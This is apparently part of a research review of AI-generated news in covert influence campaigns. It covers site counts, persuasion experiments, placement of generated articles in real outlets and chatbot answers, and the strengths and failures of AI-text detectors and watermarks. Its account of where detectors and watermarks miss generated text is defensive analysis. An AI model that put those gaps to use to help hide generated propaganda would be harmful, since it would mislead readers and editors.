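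The change in sources and a second test are better evidence of a wider range of subjects. In the second test, a classifier scored articles from June and October for whether they mentioned particular subjects. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while the score for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The wars in Ukraine and Israel did not account for the rise in guns and crime. The new subjects may reflect Fox News's coverage as much as any plan by the operators.

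To find out whether the articles had become less effective, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten copied ones from the earlier period and ten rewritten by the model from the later one. Both sets moved readers towards the author's main claim. The copied articles did so slightly more, but the difference could easily be chance, and readers found the website about equally credible in both cases. Human propagandists and partisan journalists wrote the earlier articles, so the comparison was a realistic test of the model's rewrites. The result is based on only twenty articles about one subject.

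### Counting the sites

If generated outlets are cheap, there should be more of them. NewsGuard's first count, in April 2023, identified 49 news sites written mostly or entirely by AI, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. O'Connor (2024) reported in *Watch Out* that the count had reached 1,121 by November 2024. In March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) put it at 3,006, more than double the figure a year earlier, and said it was growing by 300 to 500 a month.

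Even 300 new sites a month would add 3,600 in a year, more than the total, so the faster growth must be recent. Some of it probably comes from better detection. In 2023 the analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, which finds only carelessly edited sites. By 2026 they were using an automatic detector from Pangram Labs and checking its results by hand. NewsGuard sells the list to advertisers and others, so it benefits commercially if the problem grows, but that is no reason to think it invented the sites.

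Most of the sites are not known to belong to a political campaign. NewsGuard has linked 358 of them, or 12 percent, to Storm-1516. According to Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues' *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, the sites usually make their money from advertising. Under the criteria listed there, a site is counted if AI produces much of its content without significant human oversight or clear disclosure, and if readers could take the site for the work of journalists. It does not have to lean left or right, or publish anything false.

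Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach identified more than 15,000 such sites in French alone, full of articles translated or paraphrased from real outlets. NewsGuard's total for 16 languages is a fifth of that, so the two counts must use very different definitions or search methods, and neither can confirm the other. Jordaan also reports that fewer than 300 operators run most AI news sites, so a rise in the number of sites may mean that the same people have opened more. Either way, it has become cheap to run dozens at once.

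### Copying instead of generating

In August 2026, OpenAI closed the accounts of Russian operators who had used ChatGPT mainly to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published an index of national sovereignty that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles published between September 2025 and May 2026 that the site attributed to its experts, and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One article, about migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

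Three years after ChatGPT came out, a campaign with access to it still filled its website by copying. This makes sense for a fake research institute, because a real scholar's paper costs nothing to copy and is better than anything the operators could get from a chatbot in a minute.

The sample covers only the articles with experts' names on them. The site's political message was mostly in its reports on individual countries, one of which described France as a safe whose contents its leaders were selling off. OpenAI says that its models did not write these either. It can't say whether other companies' models did, but some of the text looks like machine translation from a Slavic language. Germans nicknamed their government at the time the traffic-light coalition, and a report on Germany calls it the "Svetofor coalition", from the Russian word for a traffic light.

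Like the institute, Storm-1516 surrounds its own message with cheap filler, but it generates that filler, whereas the institute copied most of the material OpenAI sampled. Copying suits a fake newspaper less well than a fake institute because news goes out of date within a day, the articles need the right slant, and anyone who searches for a sentence can find the original.

### What kept campaigns small

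Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people around the 2016 American election and published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height. DC Weekly alone probably published more than that after it adopted AI. But the agency's output included memes, comments and Facebook groups, and its staff also had to maintain hundreds of invented identities. They produced only two or three pieces per employee a week, so writing evidently did not take up most of their time.

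Even when articles cost almost nothing to generate, a campaign has other expenses, such as what Storm-1516 pays to have its stories published. The South African received about €620 for one article, which would pay for several thousand generated ones on the assumptions above. A campaign with a fixed budget can therefore produce far more articles than before but cannot place many more of them where people will see them.

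The saving matters most to groups that could not have afforded writers, or had none who knew the language. In *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025), C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection company Alethea, said that generative AI had lowered the "cost of entry" enough for many more firms to offer influence campaigns as a service. This is one investigator's judgment, and the counts of sites can't test it because they don't show how many new operators run them.

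The evidence supports the claims that models will write the articles, well enough to fill a site and for a small fraction of a writer's wage, but not that writing was what generally held campaigns back. Campaigns that copied articles could already publish as much as they liked, provided someone else had written what they needed. A model removes that condition for them, and one operator can then give a whole group of sites fresh news every day with the same politics. This adds pages and sites to a campaign at little extra cost, but it doesn't bring in readers.

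## Whether such articles reach and persuade readers

For a campaign to mislead anyone, people have to come across its articles, and some of them have to believe what they read. The two steps multiply:

people persuaded = readers × (share who agree after reading − share who would have agreed anyway)

If an article raises agreement with its main claim by 20 percentage points and 50 people read it, it persuades ten of them. An article that raises agreement by only one point persuades 10,000 people if a million read it. A campaign can therefore change almost nobody's mind even if its articles are highly persuasive in experiments. Most of the evidence covers either persuasion or reach, but not both. Experiments measure persuasion among people who are paid to read the articles, while investigations of real campaigns mostly record where the articles appeared.

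### When people do read them

Josh Goldstein and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, published in PNAS Nexus in 2024 as *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They started with six articles from covert Iranian or Russian campaigns. They gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, a sentence or two containing each article's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of the style, and had it write new versions. The study included 8,221 Americans. When participants had read nothing about an article's main claim, 24.4 percent agreed with it. Agreement was 47.4 percent after they read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent after they read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles therefore increased agreement by more than four-fifths as much as the human-written ones.

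These effects are large, but few Americans had thought about some of the claims, such as that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund a wall on the Mexican border. Giving someone an opinion on a new subject is easier than changing an existing one. Respondents also gave their views while the article was fresh in their minds. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a slanted article would change a reader's mind about abortion or whom to vote for.

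Wack and colleagues' experiment with articles from DC Weekly had a similar result. Both experiments suggest that a campaign loses little persuasive power by replacing human writers with language models. But neither compared an article in the persona of a partisan outlet with one on the same facts without a persona, so they do not show how much the persona adds to an article's persuasiveness.

A partisan persona may add very little to an article's persuasiveness. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) cites two 2025 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues. In one, tailoring generated political messages to the individual reader increased their effect by less than one percentage point. In the other, having the model play a partisan made it hardly any more persuasive, and participants identified the intended party only 46 percent of the time. Kennedy and colleagues' annotators did much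 better with economic articles, but they had written guidelines and were looking for a stance. Hackenburg and colleagues' results don't settle the question for news, where a persona can also affect which facts readers see and give the article an outlet's reputation.

### Softer words and different framing

In their own experiments, Feroz and Kunst used a model to remove slant rather than add it. They took 20 opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, and kept the ten that a sample of 121 conservatives trusted least. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote those ten. In one experiment it could only replace emotional words with milder ones, and in the other it could restructure whole sentences to suit "a conservative communication style".

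| Version | Headline |
|---|---|
| Original | Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate |
| Milder words | Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate |
| Reframed | Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination |

In the experiment with milder words, 176 Republicans each read ten headlines, a random mixture of originals and rewrites. They rated how trustworthy each headline was, whether it told the whole story, and how open they were to considering its perspective. The milder words made no difference to any of the ratings.

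One reason may be that the change was hard to notice. When 100 other conservatives saw both versions side by side, they rated the anti-conservative bias of the originals at 63.1 out of 100 and that of the rewrites at 59.4. People who see so little difference when they compare the versions directly are unlikely to react to it when they see only one.

Reframing worked better, raising all three ratings among conservatives without causing a backlash among liberals, who might have been expected to find the headlines watered down. This suggests that readers respond more to how a text presents an issue than to individual loaded words. If so, word counts like those in *LLMpedia* may be a poor guide to how slanted an article seems to readers.

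However, the reframed headlines also made weaker claims. The original subheading stated that the White House was making it easier for businesses to discriminate. The reframed one said that the White House intended to simplify hiring regulations, which "could permit" discrimination. The reframed version added this aim, although the instructions prohibited new facts. Conservatives may have trusted it because it was more cautious, or because it included the other side's reason for the policy, and not because it sounded conservative. Readers can also trust a headline that reports someone's view without adopting that view.

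The experiments measured trust in headlines, not opinions about the policies in them. They did not test liberals on headlines from a conservative outlet or add slant to neutral news. The results don't show that a heavily slanted article fails to persuade people who already agree with it, but they do give a campaign aimed at readers on the other side a reason to write with restraint.

The researchers also repeated the experiments with simulated readers, language models each given the demographic profile and questionnaire scores of a real participant. The simulated conservatives responded to the milder words, unlike the real ones. In the reframing experiment, the models mostly predicted the direction of the effects correctly but exaggerated some of them, and three of the six models wrongly predicted a backlash among liberals. An operator who tests propaganda on simulated readers would probably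 be too optimistic about its effect on real people.

### The distribution objection

Many investigators think the main obstacle for a campaign is getting people to see its articles, not writing them. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company's services had not significantly increased the audience of the campaigns it had stopped. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator, said that the operators still had "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it", according to Michigan Public (2024). LAist reported that Nimmo also argued that generated content is ineffective unless a distribution system puts it in front of people in a credible way.

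People already have more news than they can read, and a new website starts with no visitors, however many articles it contains.

In 2024, Iranian operators used ChatGPT to write long articles for five websites that posed as American news outlets, some progressive and others conservative. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* reported no sign that anyone had shared the articles on social media. It placed the campaign at the low end of Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures from 1 to 6 how far a campaign's material spreads beyond its own accounts. Category 2 means the operators were active on several platforms, but there was no evidence that real people picked up their content or shared it widely.

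OpenAI had earlier given one Russian campaign a higher rating, category 3, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with other organisations, according to the company's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). The campaign's main account on X had 172 followers.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in finding that its products did not help propagandists, and its investigators can count shares and followers more easily than they can count people who read an article and never mention it. Still, 172 followers is a tiny audience. Better writing can itself get an article into a place that already has readers, so the objection is weaker where it assumes that writing and distribution are separate problems.

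### Iranian bylines in real outlets

OpenAI described a campaign it called Bogus Bylines in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026. Operators in Iran invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American, and offered their articles to real publications. According to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), the operators gave ChatGPT drafts in English and asked it to assess them against an outlet's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions and, once the operators had approved them, wrote an email to the editor. The guidelines served as a kind of outlet profile that the operators didn't have to write themselves.

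Accounts of the campaign agree on almost 100 articles but differ on the number of outlets. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) gives about a dozen and Mina more than a dozen. Сизов (2026) gives the highest figure, at least 20, in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях*, a Ukrainian report that draws on the Washington Post. The counts may differ partly because some include outlets that only republished an article. The articles were concentrated in a few outlets. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that at least 21 appeared under four of the names in the Middle East Monitor, a British site.

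The Iranian articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, at a rate of about six a month. DC Weekly published more than that in an hour or two. But the Iranian articles had an existing audience, and some of the outlets promoted them on social media. One of those outlets had almost two million Facebook subscribers in August.

The same operators also posted large numbers of comments, often minutes apart. More than two dozen series of hostile replies targeted Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in Britain. Iran Journal reports that the comments typically received only a few likes, many from the campaign's own accounts. The operators still reported success internally by counting the views of the posts they had commented on, which OpenAI called misleading. OpenAI placed the comments in category 2 and the articles in category 4.

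This comparison is useful because the operators and the model were the same, and only the means of distribution clearly favoured the articles. It supports the idea that placement matters more than volume. But the ratings make the contrast look more precise than it is. Category 4 is for material that spreads beyond social media into other media, so a campaign that places articles in news outlets earns it almost by definition, regardless of how many people read them.

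Good writing helped one column get into the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. The column, supposedly by Ervin B. Hoskins, was about the cost to Americans of the war with Iran. It came through PeaceVoice, a small liberal organisation in Oregon that had been sending the paper columns for years. Because of that relationship, the publisher, David Adlerstein, did not check who Hoskins was. Adlerstein said the paper didn't usually run PeaceVoice's columns because the area is strongly Republican, but this one seemed thought-provoking and wasn't a harsh attack on Donald Trump that would have put off most readers, as Сизов reports.

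The column's moderate tone thus helped it reach conservative readers, as Feroz and Kunst's reframing results would suggest. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the AI-assisted language read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian campaign would have found this much harder a few years ago. In this case, distribution depended partly on the quality of the writing, which a model helped with.

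Not every placement required good writing. Hoskins's posts on the progressive site Daily Kos appeared in its community section, where anyone can publish without prior review by the staff. Adlerstein didn't check the author's identity because of trust in an intermediary, not because of the quality of the prose. A language model can produce a suitable column, but the Florida paper was receptive because PeaceVoice had spent years sending real ones.

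In the same report, OpenAI described a Russian operation that relied even less on generated articles. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported such an event. After a Polish news story about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching operation it has found, because a politician responded publicly. The staged event probably got more attention than a fake newspaper would have. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

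### Local papers with one candidate each

Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) described ten websites that looked like local newspapers, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. They belonged to a group of 37 sites, identified by the digital security firm VisionHeight, that promoted mostly Democratic candidates for many offices. The source code of one of the ten, the Kalamazoo Beacon, said that it reported on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about one candidate, Sean McCann.

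NPR could not find out who ran the sites. The House Democrats' campaign arm and JoAnna Mendoza of Arizona, one of the candidates the sites promoted, both denied involvement. The deception is mainly about the outlet and its sponsor, since a reader in Kalamazoo has no reason to suspect that a local paper exists only to promote one politician.

The case is a good test of the distribution objection because the site hardly needed AI for the writing. One person could write 16 articles in a couple of weeks without it. But AI clearly did give the site a route to readers. When a reporter asked ChatGPT which candidates in the district cared about affordability, it listed McCann first, credited McCann with the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Beacon.

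The evidence for AI authorship is more direct at another American site, The Wire by Acutus. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes an email in which the site's reporter "Michael Chen" asked an advocacy group to comment on a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email already gave the story's title and offered only written questions and answers, and searches found nobody of that name connected with the site. The article also infers a link between the site and a political consultancy that works for OpenAI's super PAC. If a program sent the email, generated outlets can now request original quotations, which they have usually lacked. Such quotations could make a site look more like a working newspaper, though it would still have to find readers.

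### Reaching readers through chatbots

A chatbot that answers questions about the news usually runs a web search, reads some of the results and summarises them with links. A false newspaper can therefore reach people without regular visitors if a chatbot finds it when someone asks about its subject. This is most likely when few other pages cover the question, such as a candidate's detailed position on the cost of living in one district, and less likely for a large national story, which has thousands of competing pages.

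Earlier experiments give a reason to expect this pattern. Khan and colleagues found that models often prefer one outlet to another because of its name alone. An unknown outlet should therefore do badly against a famous one, but not on subjects that no famous outlet has covered.

Whether articles reach readers this way also depends on decisions by a few companies. According to Huo, ChatGPT's answers picked up the sites that promoted Democrats, while Google's products avoided promoting them. The articles were the same, so their quality cannot explain the difference. Finding the sites' material in a chatbot's answer to a test question also doesn't show how many voters asked something similar, or whether the answer influenced them.

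Russia's Pravda network is a group of sites that pose as independent news portals while republishing stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. In *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, examined whether chatbots cite this network and other state-aligned sources. In October and November 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini roughly 180 questions on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions between China and Taiwan. Some questions were neutral, others favoured one side, and all included a request for sources.

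FDD's main finding is that state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57 percent of responses. Most of that figure depends on a disputed decision to count Al Jazeera, which alone appeared in 52 percent. FDD counts it as propaganda because Qatar's government funds it and restricts the media, but does not count the BBC, which it considers editorially independent. It is also unclear what these percentages are shares of. If each question went to all three chatbots, there were about 540 answers, and 52 percent of those would be 281, but the chatbots cited Al Jazeera only 228 times in total. The figures would fit better if 52 percent were the share of questions for which at least one chatbot cited Al Jazeera.

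Chatbots cited Pravda or TASS, Russia's official news agency, for 20 percent of the audit's neutral questions about Ukraine. There were only about 20 such questions, so this amounts to four questions or, at most, a dozen answers. The figure also combines the Pravda network, which hides its origin, with TASS, which does not. In one example, Claude cited Pravda when asked for the latest casualty figures, although a Google search for the same question did not return it in the first 100 results. Chatbots sometimes send people to such sites, but the audit is not a reliable measure of how often, and newer models may behave differently.

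FDD suggests that access explains much of the pattern. It cites a BuzzStream study in which 71 percent of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles, whereas state media are usually free and open to them. That would give propaganda an advantage unrelated to how well it is written. A site of generated news has the same advantage, since its operators want as many people and programs as possible to read it.

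A chatbot's citation of an article does not show that readers believe it. FDD found that the cited pages were often more extreme than the chatbot's answer, so someone who reads only the answer may get a milder version. Its main example is not very convincing. ChatGPT stated that more than 50 percent of Gaza was under some form of Israeli control and cited pages with figures of 70 and 81 percent, but the 81 percent included areas under displacement orders, so the sources were not all measuring the same thing. In the Kalamazoo case, the slant appeared in the answer itself, where a user could absorb it without seeing the site.

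### Recommendation systems

News apps and social media feeds also rank articles for readers, usually by what each person has read before. If the ranking program favours the style of generated articles, they could reach people who aren't looking for them. Beizhe Hu, Qiang Sheng and colleagues simulated this in their 2025 paper *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, using a collection they built of about 56,000 generated news items. As generated news was added, real news gradually lost its advantage over fake news in the rankings.

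The simulation measured positions in a ranking, not what people believed after reading. It also compared real news with fake news, so it doesn't show whether accurate but one-sided articles would gain in the same way. And a commercial feed can exclude a site, as Google seems to have done with the sites in Huo's investigation. The result shows a way volume could turn into reach, which is the missing step according to the distribution objection, but nobody has shown this happening to a real campaign's articles.

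### Effects on belief outside experiments

None of these investigations measured readers' beliefs before and after they read the planted articles. The evidence that generated articles change beliefs comes from surveys in which researchers showed people an article. Applying those results to a real campaign requires assuming that people read the article with similar attention, that the effect lasts, and that nothing else they read counteracts it.

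Many people will see only the headlines of a campaign's articles, so experiments in which participants read whole articles may overstate the campaign's effect on them. Feroz and Kunst cite an estimate that users never clicked on 59 percent of the links shared on Twitter, and a study of Facebook in which people forwarded about three-quarters of news links without first clicking on them. Such experiments may also understate the effect on regular readers of a partisan site, who may see the same claim every week, because a survey participant typically reads only one article on a subject.

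Small effects would be hard to detect even if researchers tried. Suppose they compare people who saw a campaign's articles with similar people who did not, and about half of each group agrees with the campaign's claim. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share who agree and d is the difference to be detected. The constants give an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.01, n is about 39,000. The county where the Port St. Joe Star appears has only about 15,000 inhabitants. The lack of measured effects is therefore no proof that such articles have none, but it gives no support to claims that they swing elections either.

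Campaigns like these can also do harm without persuading anyone of their message. Daily Kos's founder, Markos Moulitsas, said that members of its community already accused each other of being bots or fake accounts simply for disagreeing, and that the Iranian operation made this worse. A reader who learns that Ervin B. Hoskins never existed may reject everything published under that name about the war and still become more suspicious of unfamiliar freelancers, including real ones.

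## What detection can establish, and what it cannot

The Florida newspaper that printed Ervin B. Hoskins's column could have run it through an AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. A positive result would have shown at most that the columnist used a model, as honest freelancers also do. It would not have shown that Hoskins did not exist or that the column came from Iran. An editor in this position has to ask whether a model wrote the text, whether the text is slanted, and whether someone is hiding behind it. The answer to one question does not settle the others, as these cases show:

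| Text | Written by a model | Slanted | Hidden operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written column in an openly conservative magazine | No | Yes | No |
| Weather report that an honest newspaper generates | Yes | No | No |
| Articles that the International Burke Institute copied from the internet | Probably not | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Typical article on Storm-1516's French sites | Yes | Yes | Yes |

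### How programs recognise generated text

Most detectors are trained classifiers. A developer collects texts by people and by language models, labels them, and adjusts the classifier until it gives the generated texts higher scores. The developer then chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more generated texts but raises the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags. A classifier needs training examples that resemble the texts it will be used on, and new examples when new language models come out. Pangram, the commercial detector that NewsGuard uses to find AI-written sites, is retrained on texts it has misclassified.

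Probability-based detectors don't need labelled examples. They use the fact that text from one language model tends to be predictable to another, so its perplexity is low. But an unusual subject can make generated text hard to predict too. *DACTYL* describes a case in which GPT-4 wrote a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Two detectors failed to recognise them as generated, because "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely appear together. A method called Binoculars corrects for this by using two models:

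score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

The log-perplexity measures how improbable the actual words are under the first model. The log-cross-perplexity measures how improbable one model's predictions are under the other at the same points in the text, which shows how hard the subject is to predict in general. The score is the first figure divided by the second. In an invented example, a human-written news article and the capybara text both have a log-perplexity of 3.2. The news article also has a log-cross-perplexity of 3.2, so it scores 1. The capybara text has a log-cross-perplexity of 4.0, because nearly any sentence about such an animal would be improbable, so it scores 0.8. The lower score suggests that a machine wrote it. Binoculars needs a fairly long text and two suitable models that the user can run.

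A watermark is a pattern that the model's provider adds to text as the model writes it. When several words would be equally natural, a secret key influences which one the model picks, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic explains how Claude's new text watermark works, flags its limitations*. The pattern consists only of word choices, so it survives copying and pasting, as GeekWire points out. Someone with the key can test whether a text follows the pattern more often than it would by chance.

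In a simple version of such a scheme, the key marks a different half of the vocabulary as favoured at each step. A person who doesn't know the key will use favoured tokens about half the time. If a text has T tokens and g of them are favoured, the test calculates

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

If the watermark raises the favoured share to 60 percent, a text of 200 tokens has 120 favoured ones and a z of 2.8. About 0.3 percent of human-written texts would score as high by chance. With 800 tokens, z is 5.7, and only about one human-written text in 100 million would score as high. Anthropic's method may differ in its details, but any statistical pattern is easier to detect in a longer text. A watermark's false positive rate can also be calculated, whereas a classifier's has to be measured by testing it on human writing.

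Watermarks depend on the provider's cooperation. OpenAI dropped its plan to watermark ChatGPT's text in 2024 after almost 30 percent of users in a company survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it did so, Search Engine Journal reports. Since then, the EU has introduced a voluntary code of practice on marking AI output. About 190 organisations have signed it, but only 82 signed the section on marking, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. The code does not require watermarks in free-form text of fewer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). One of the experts who led the drafting said that a watermark lowers quality only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

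The absence of a watermark proves little. The text could be too short, or it could come from an older model or an altered open-weight model like those that Recorded Future believes Storm-1516 runs on its own servers. Most readers also can't check for a watermark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company's detector is available only to groups such as regulators, the media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some business customers.

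Finding a watermark doesn't prove that a model wrote the article. A press officer who writes a press release and asks Claude to tidy or translate it could end up with a marked text, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* says the mark shows that Claude "touched" the text at some point. Anthropic's watermark also contains no information about the user, so it cannot help identify a hidden operator.

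### Detectors on news and outlet personas

*DACTYL*, the corpus in which models wrote as journalists at eight named outlets, is the best available test of detectors on articles written in an outlet's persona. Its creators, Shantanu Thorat and Andrew Caines, also prompted the models with the headline and first 20 tokens of a human-written article. The 11 models, none newer than early 2025, produced 17,600 articles.

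Thorat and Caines then tested nine existing detectors on a portion of these articles and on human-written news. Their main score counts only the thresholds at which a detector catches at least half the generated texts and wrongly flags at most 5 percent of the human-written ones. A perfect detector scores 100, and one that cannot meet both conditions at any threshold scores 0. These are the results for six of the nine, separated by whether the original headlines came from real or fake news:

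| Detector | Real news | Fake news |
|---|---|---|
| Fakespot | 95.6 | 91.2 |
| Pangram | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| Desklib | 90.4 | 97.6 |
| Binoculars | 88.0 | 95.3 |
| SuperAnnotate | 72.8 | 61.1 |
| MAGE | 0.0 | 22.5 |

News was the easiest of the six kinds of text in the corpus to detect, and tweets were the hardest. Every detector except Pangram scored zero on tweets. A detector's success on articles is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the short posts that promote them.

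Detection scores depended much less on the outlet than on the detector. Averaged over the seven detectors that worked reasonably well on news, scores were 81 to 83 for the British outlets and 83 to 86 for the American ones. Thorat and Caines think British spelling explains the gap, since some detectors had probably seen less of it in training.

These results don't show whether a persona makes an article harder to detect, because the models used one for every news article they wrote. The human-written articles came from a general collection made before 2018, not from the eight outlets, so the detectors had to distinguish imitations of The Times from older news of other kinds. That may be easier than distinguishing them from real Times articles.

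Classifiers that do well on one collection can also do badly on another. Thorat and Caines trained ten classifiers of their own, and all ten scored over 90 on the corpus under a more lenient version of the measure. On an older collection of reviews and news articles, all ten scored below 3. When tested on student essays from an unfamiliar source, the classifiers with standard training wrongly flagged at least 91 percent of the human-written essays. The best of the others, trained mainly on the human and generated texts that were hardest to tell apart, wrongly flagged 0.66 percent and caught 84 percent of the generated essays. On essays from the corpus, the classifiers with standard training had done slightly better.

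The strongest evidence on models from 2026 comes from Desai and colleagues' experiment, in which Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always identified which company's model had written a text. That success rate covers only generated texts, so it doesn't show how often Opus 5.5 would label a journalist's own writing as generated.

### Two hundred articles among ten thousand

Even when a detector is accurate, many of its flags will be wrong if generated articles are rare. Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 news articles. A hidden network generated 200 of them, and people wrote the other 9,800. The detector catches 95 percent of the generated articles and wrongly flags 1 percent of the human-written ones. It therefore flags 190 articles from the network and 98 written by people, so about a third of its 288 flags are wrong.

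In general, the share of flags that are correct is

correct share = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

where t is the share of generated articles that the detector catches, f is the false positive rate, and p is the share of all articles that are generated. Here t = 0.95, f = 0.01 and p = 0.02, which gives 0.66. If the network had published only 20 of the 10,000 articles, the same detector would flag 19 of them and about 100 by journalists, so more than four-fifths of its flags would be wrong. A detector's accuracy therefore doesn't tell an editor how far to trust a particular flag. The editor also needs an estimate of how common generated articles are.

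Judging whole sites is far more reliable. Suppose the researcher takes 30 articles from each site and suspects the site if the detector flags at least 15. On average, it will flag 0.3 articles from a human-written site and 28.5 from a site in the network. If its errors are independent, the probability of exactly k flags is

P(k) = C(30, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)³⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k articles out of 30, and q is the chance of a flag, 0.01 for a human-written site and 0.95 for one in the network. The chance of misjudging a site of either kind is less than one in a trillion.

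However, a detector's errors are unlikely to be independent. Articles on one site often share an editor, a subject and a house style, so whatever causes one false flag may cause others. Suppose a site written by people mostly reports company results in stock phrases, and the detector wrongly flags 40 percent of its articles. The site then has about an 18 percent chance of reaching 15 flags.

In the worst case, the 1 percent false positive rate means that the detector flags every article on one honest site in a hundred and none on the rest. If its misses are concentrated in the same way, about a third of the suspected sites will be innocent, the same proportion as for single articles. Statisticians describe such clustering with a correlation, r, between errors on the same site. The number of independent articles that would be equally informative is roughly

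effective number = 30 / (1 + 29r)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 30 articles provide only about as much evidence as four independent ones. A researcher can estimate the correlation by testing the detector on many sites whose authorship is known, but not by testing it on a random mixture of articles.

Honest newsrooms also use models, and testing more articles or improving the detector cannot distinguish their sites from those in the network. Suppose a local paper generates 60 percent of its articles from police notices and sports results, and an editor checks them all. The detector will flag about 17 of its 30 articles, nearly all of them correctly, but the site still does not belong to the network. Similarly, most sites on NewsGuard's list of AI-written news sites are not known to belong to any political campaign.

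### Finding what an article leaves out

Programs can estimate an article's slant from its text alone. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this on ten datasets in five languages. Models trained further on labelled examples often did better than larger models given only instructions. Neither kind can easily detect a missing fact, because a program given only one article has no record of what else its writer could have included.

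Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, look for missing facts in other outlets' coverage of the same event. Their program collects every statement from all the articles about an event and estimates which ones are important, given what another outlet reported. For each article, it then lists the important statements that the article lacks:

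omissions = important statements about the event − statements in the article

In the invented example of the bus bill, the two outlets' articles together contain nine of the ten known facts. If the program rates the two-year limit on funding as important, it will list the limit as missing from Outlet A's article. It can't list the July starting date, because both outlets left that out.

The training data covered 82 controversial events from December 2019 to January 2021, as reported by 41 news sources. Ten academics rated how important the statements were, after reading an article about the event from one of the least biased sources. The best model agreed with them 90 percent of the time on whether a statement was important. A model that called every statement important would have been right about 65 percent of the time, so the best model improved on that baseline by about 25 percentage points.

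The 90 percent figure measures only how well the program judges a statement's importance, not how well it distinguishes an omitted statement from a reworded one. The formula also does not account for which side an omission helps. Jaradat and colleagues define cherry-picking as deliberate, but a short article may omit an important statement for lack of space. They propose averaging an outlet's omissions over many events, which would reduce the effect of chance omissions. The method also needs other coverage for comparison, so it would have been little use for the Kalamazoo Beacon's articles about one candidate's plans, which may have been the only articles on the subject.

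Headlines are easier to check because the article beneath them contains much of what they leave out. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,000 news previews, each a headline with a picture. Two language models described the impression a reader would get from the preview and from the full article, then judged whether the difference was misleading. The benchmark includes only previews on which both models agreed, and half of these are misleading. Three human annotators confirmed over 94 percent of the labels in the test set.

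Most of the existing models that Li and colleagues tested missed many of the misleading previews. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters found only 42 percent of them, and the version with 235 billion found 76 percent. After the team trained the smaller version to compare the two impressions, it found 88 percent, but it also wrongly flagged 16 percent of the fair previews. If one preview in ten were misleading, the trained model would flag 88 of every 1,000 previews correctly and 144 wrongly. It might do worse on ordinary news, because the benchmark leaves out the previews on which the two models disagreed.

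Li and colleagues also found that misleading previews usually left out a piece of background rather than recasting the whole story. A search for loaded language would miss that kind of omission in generated articles.

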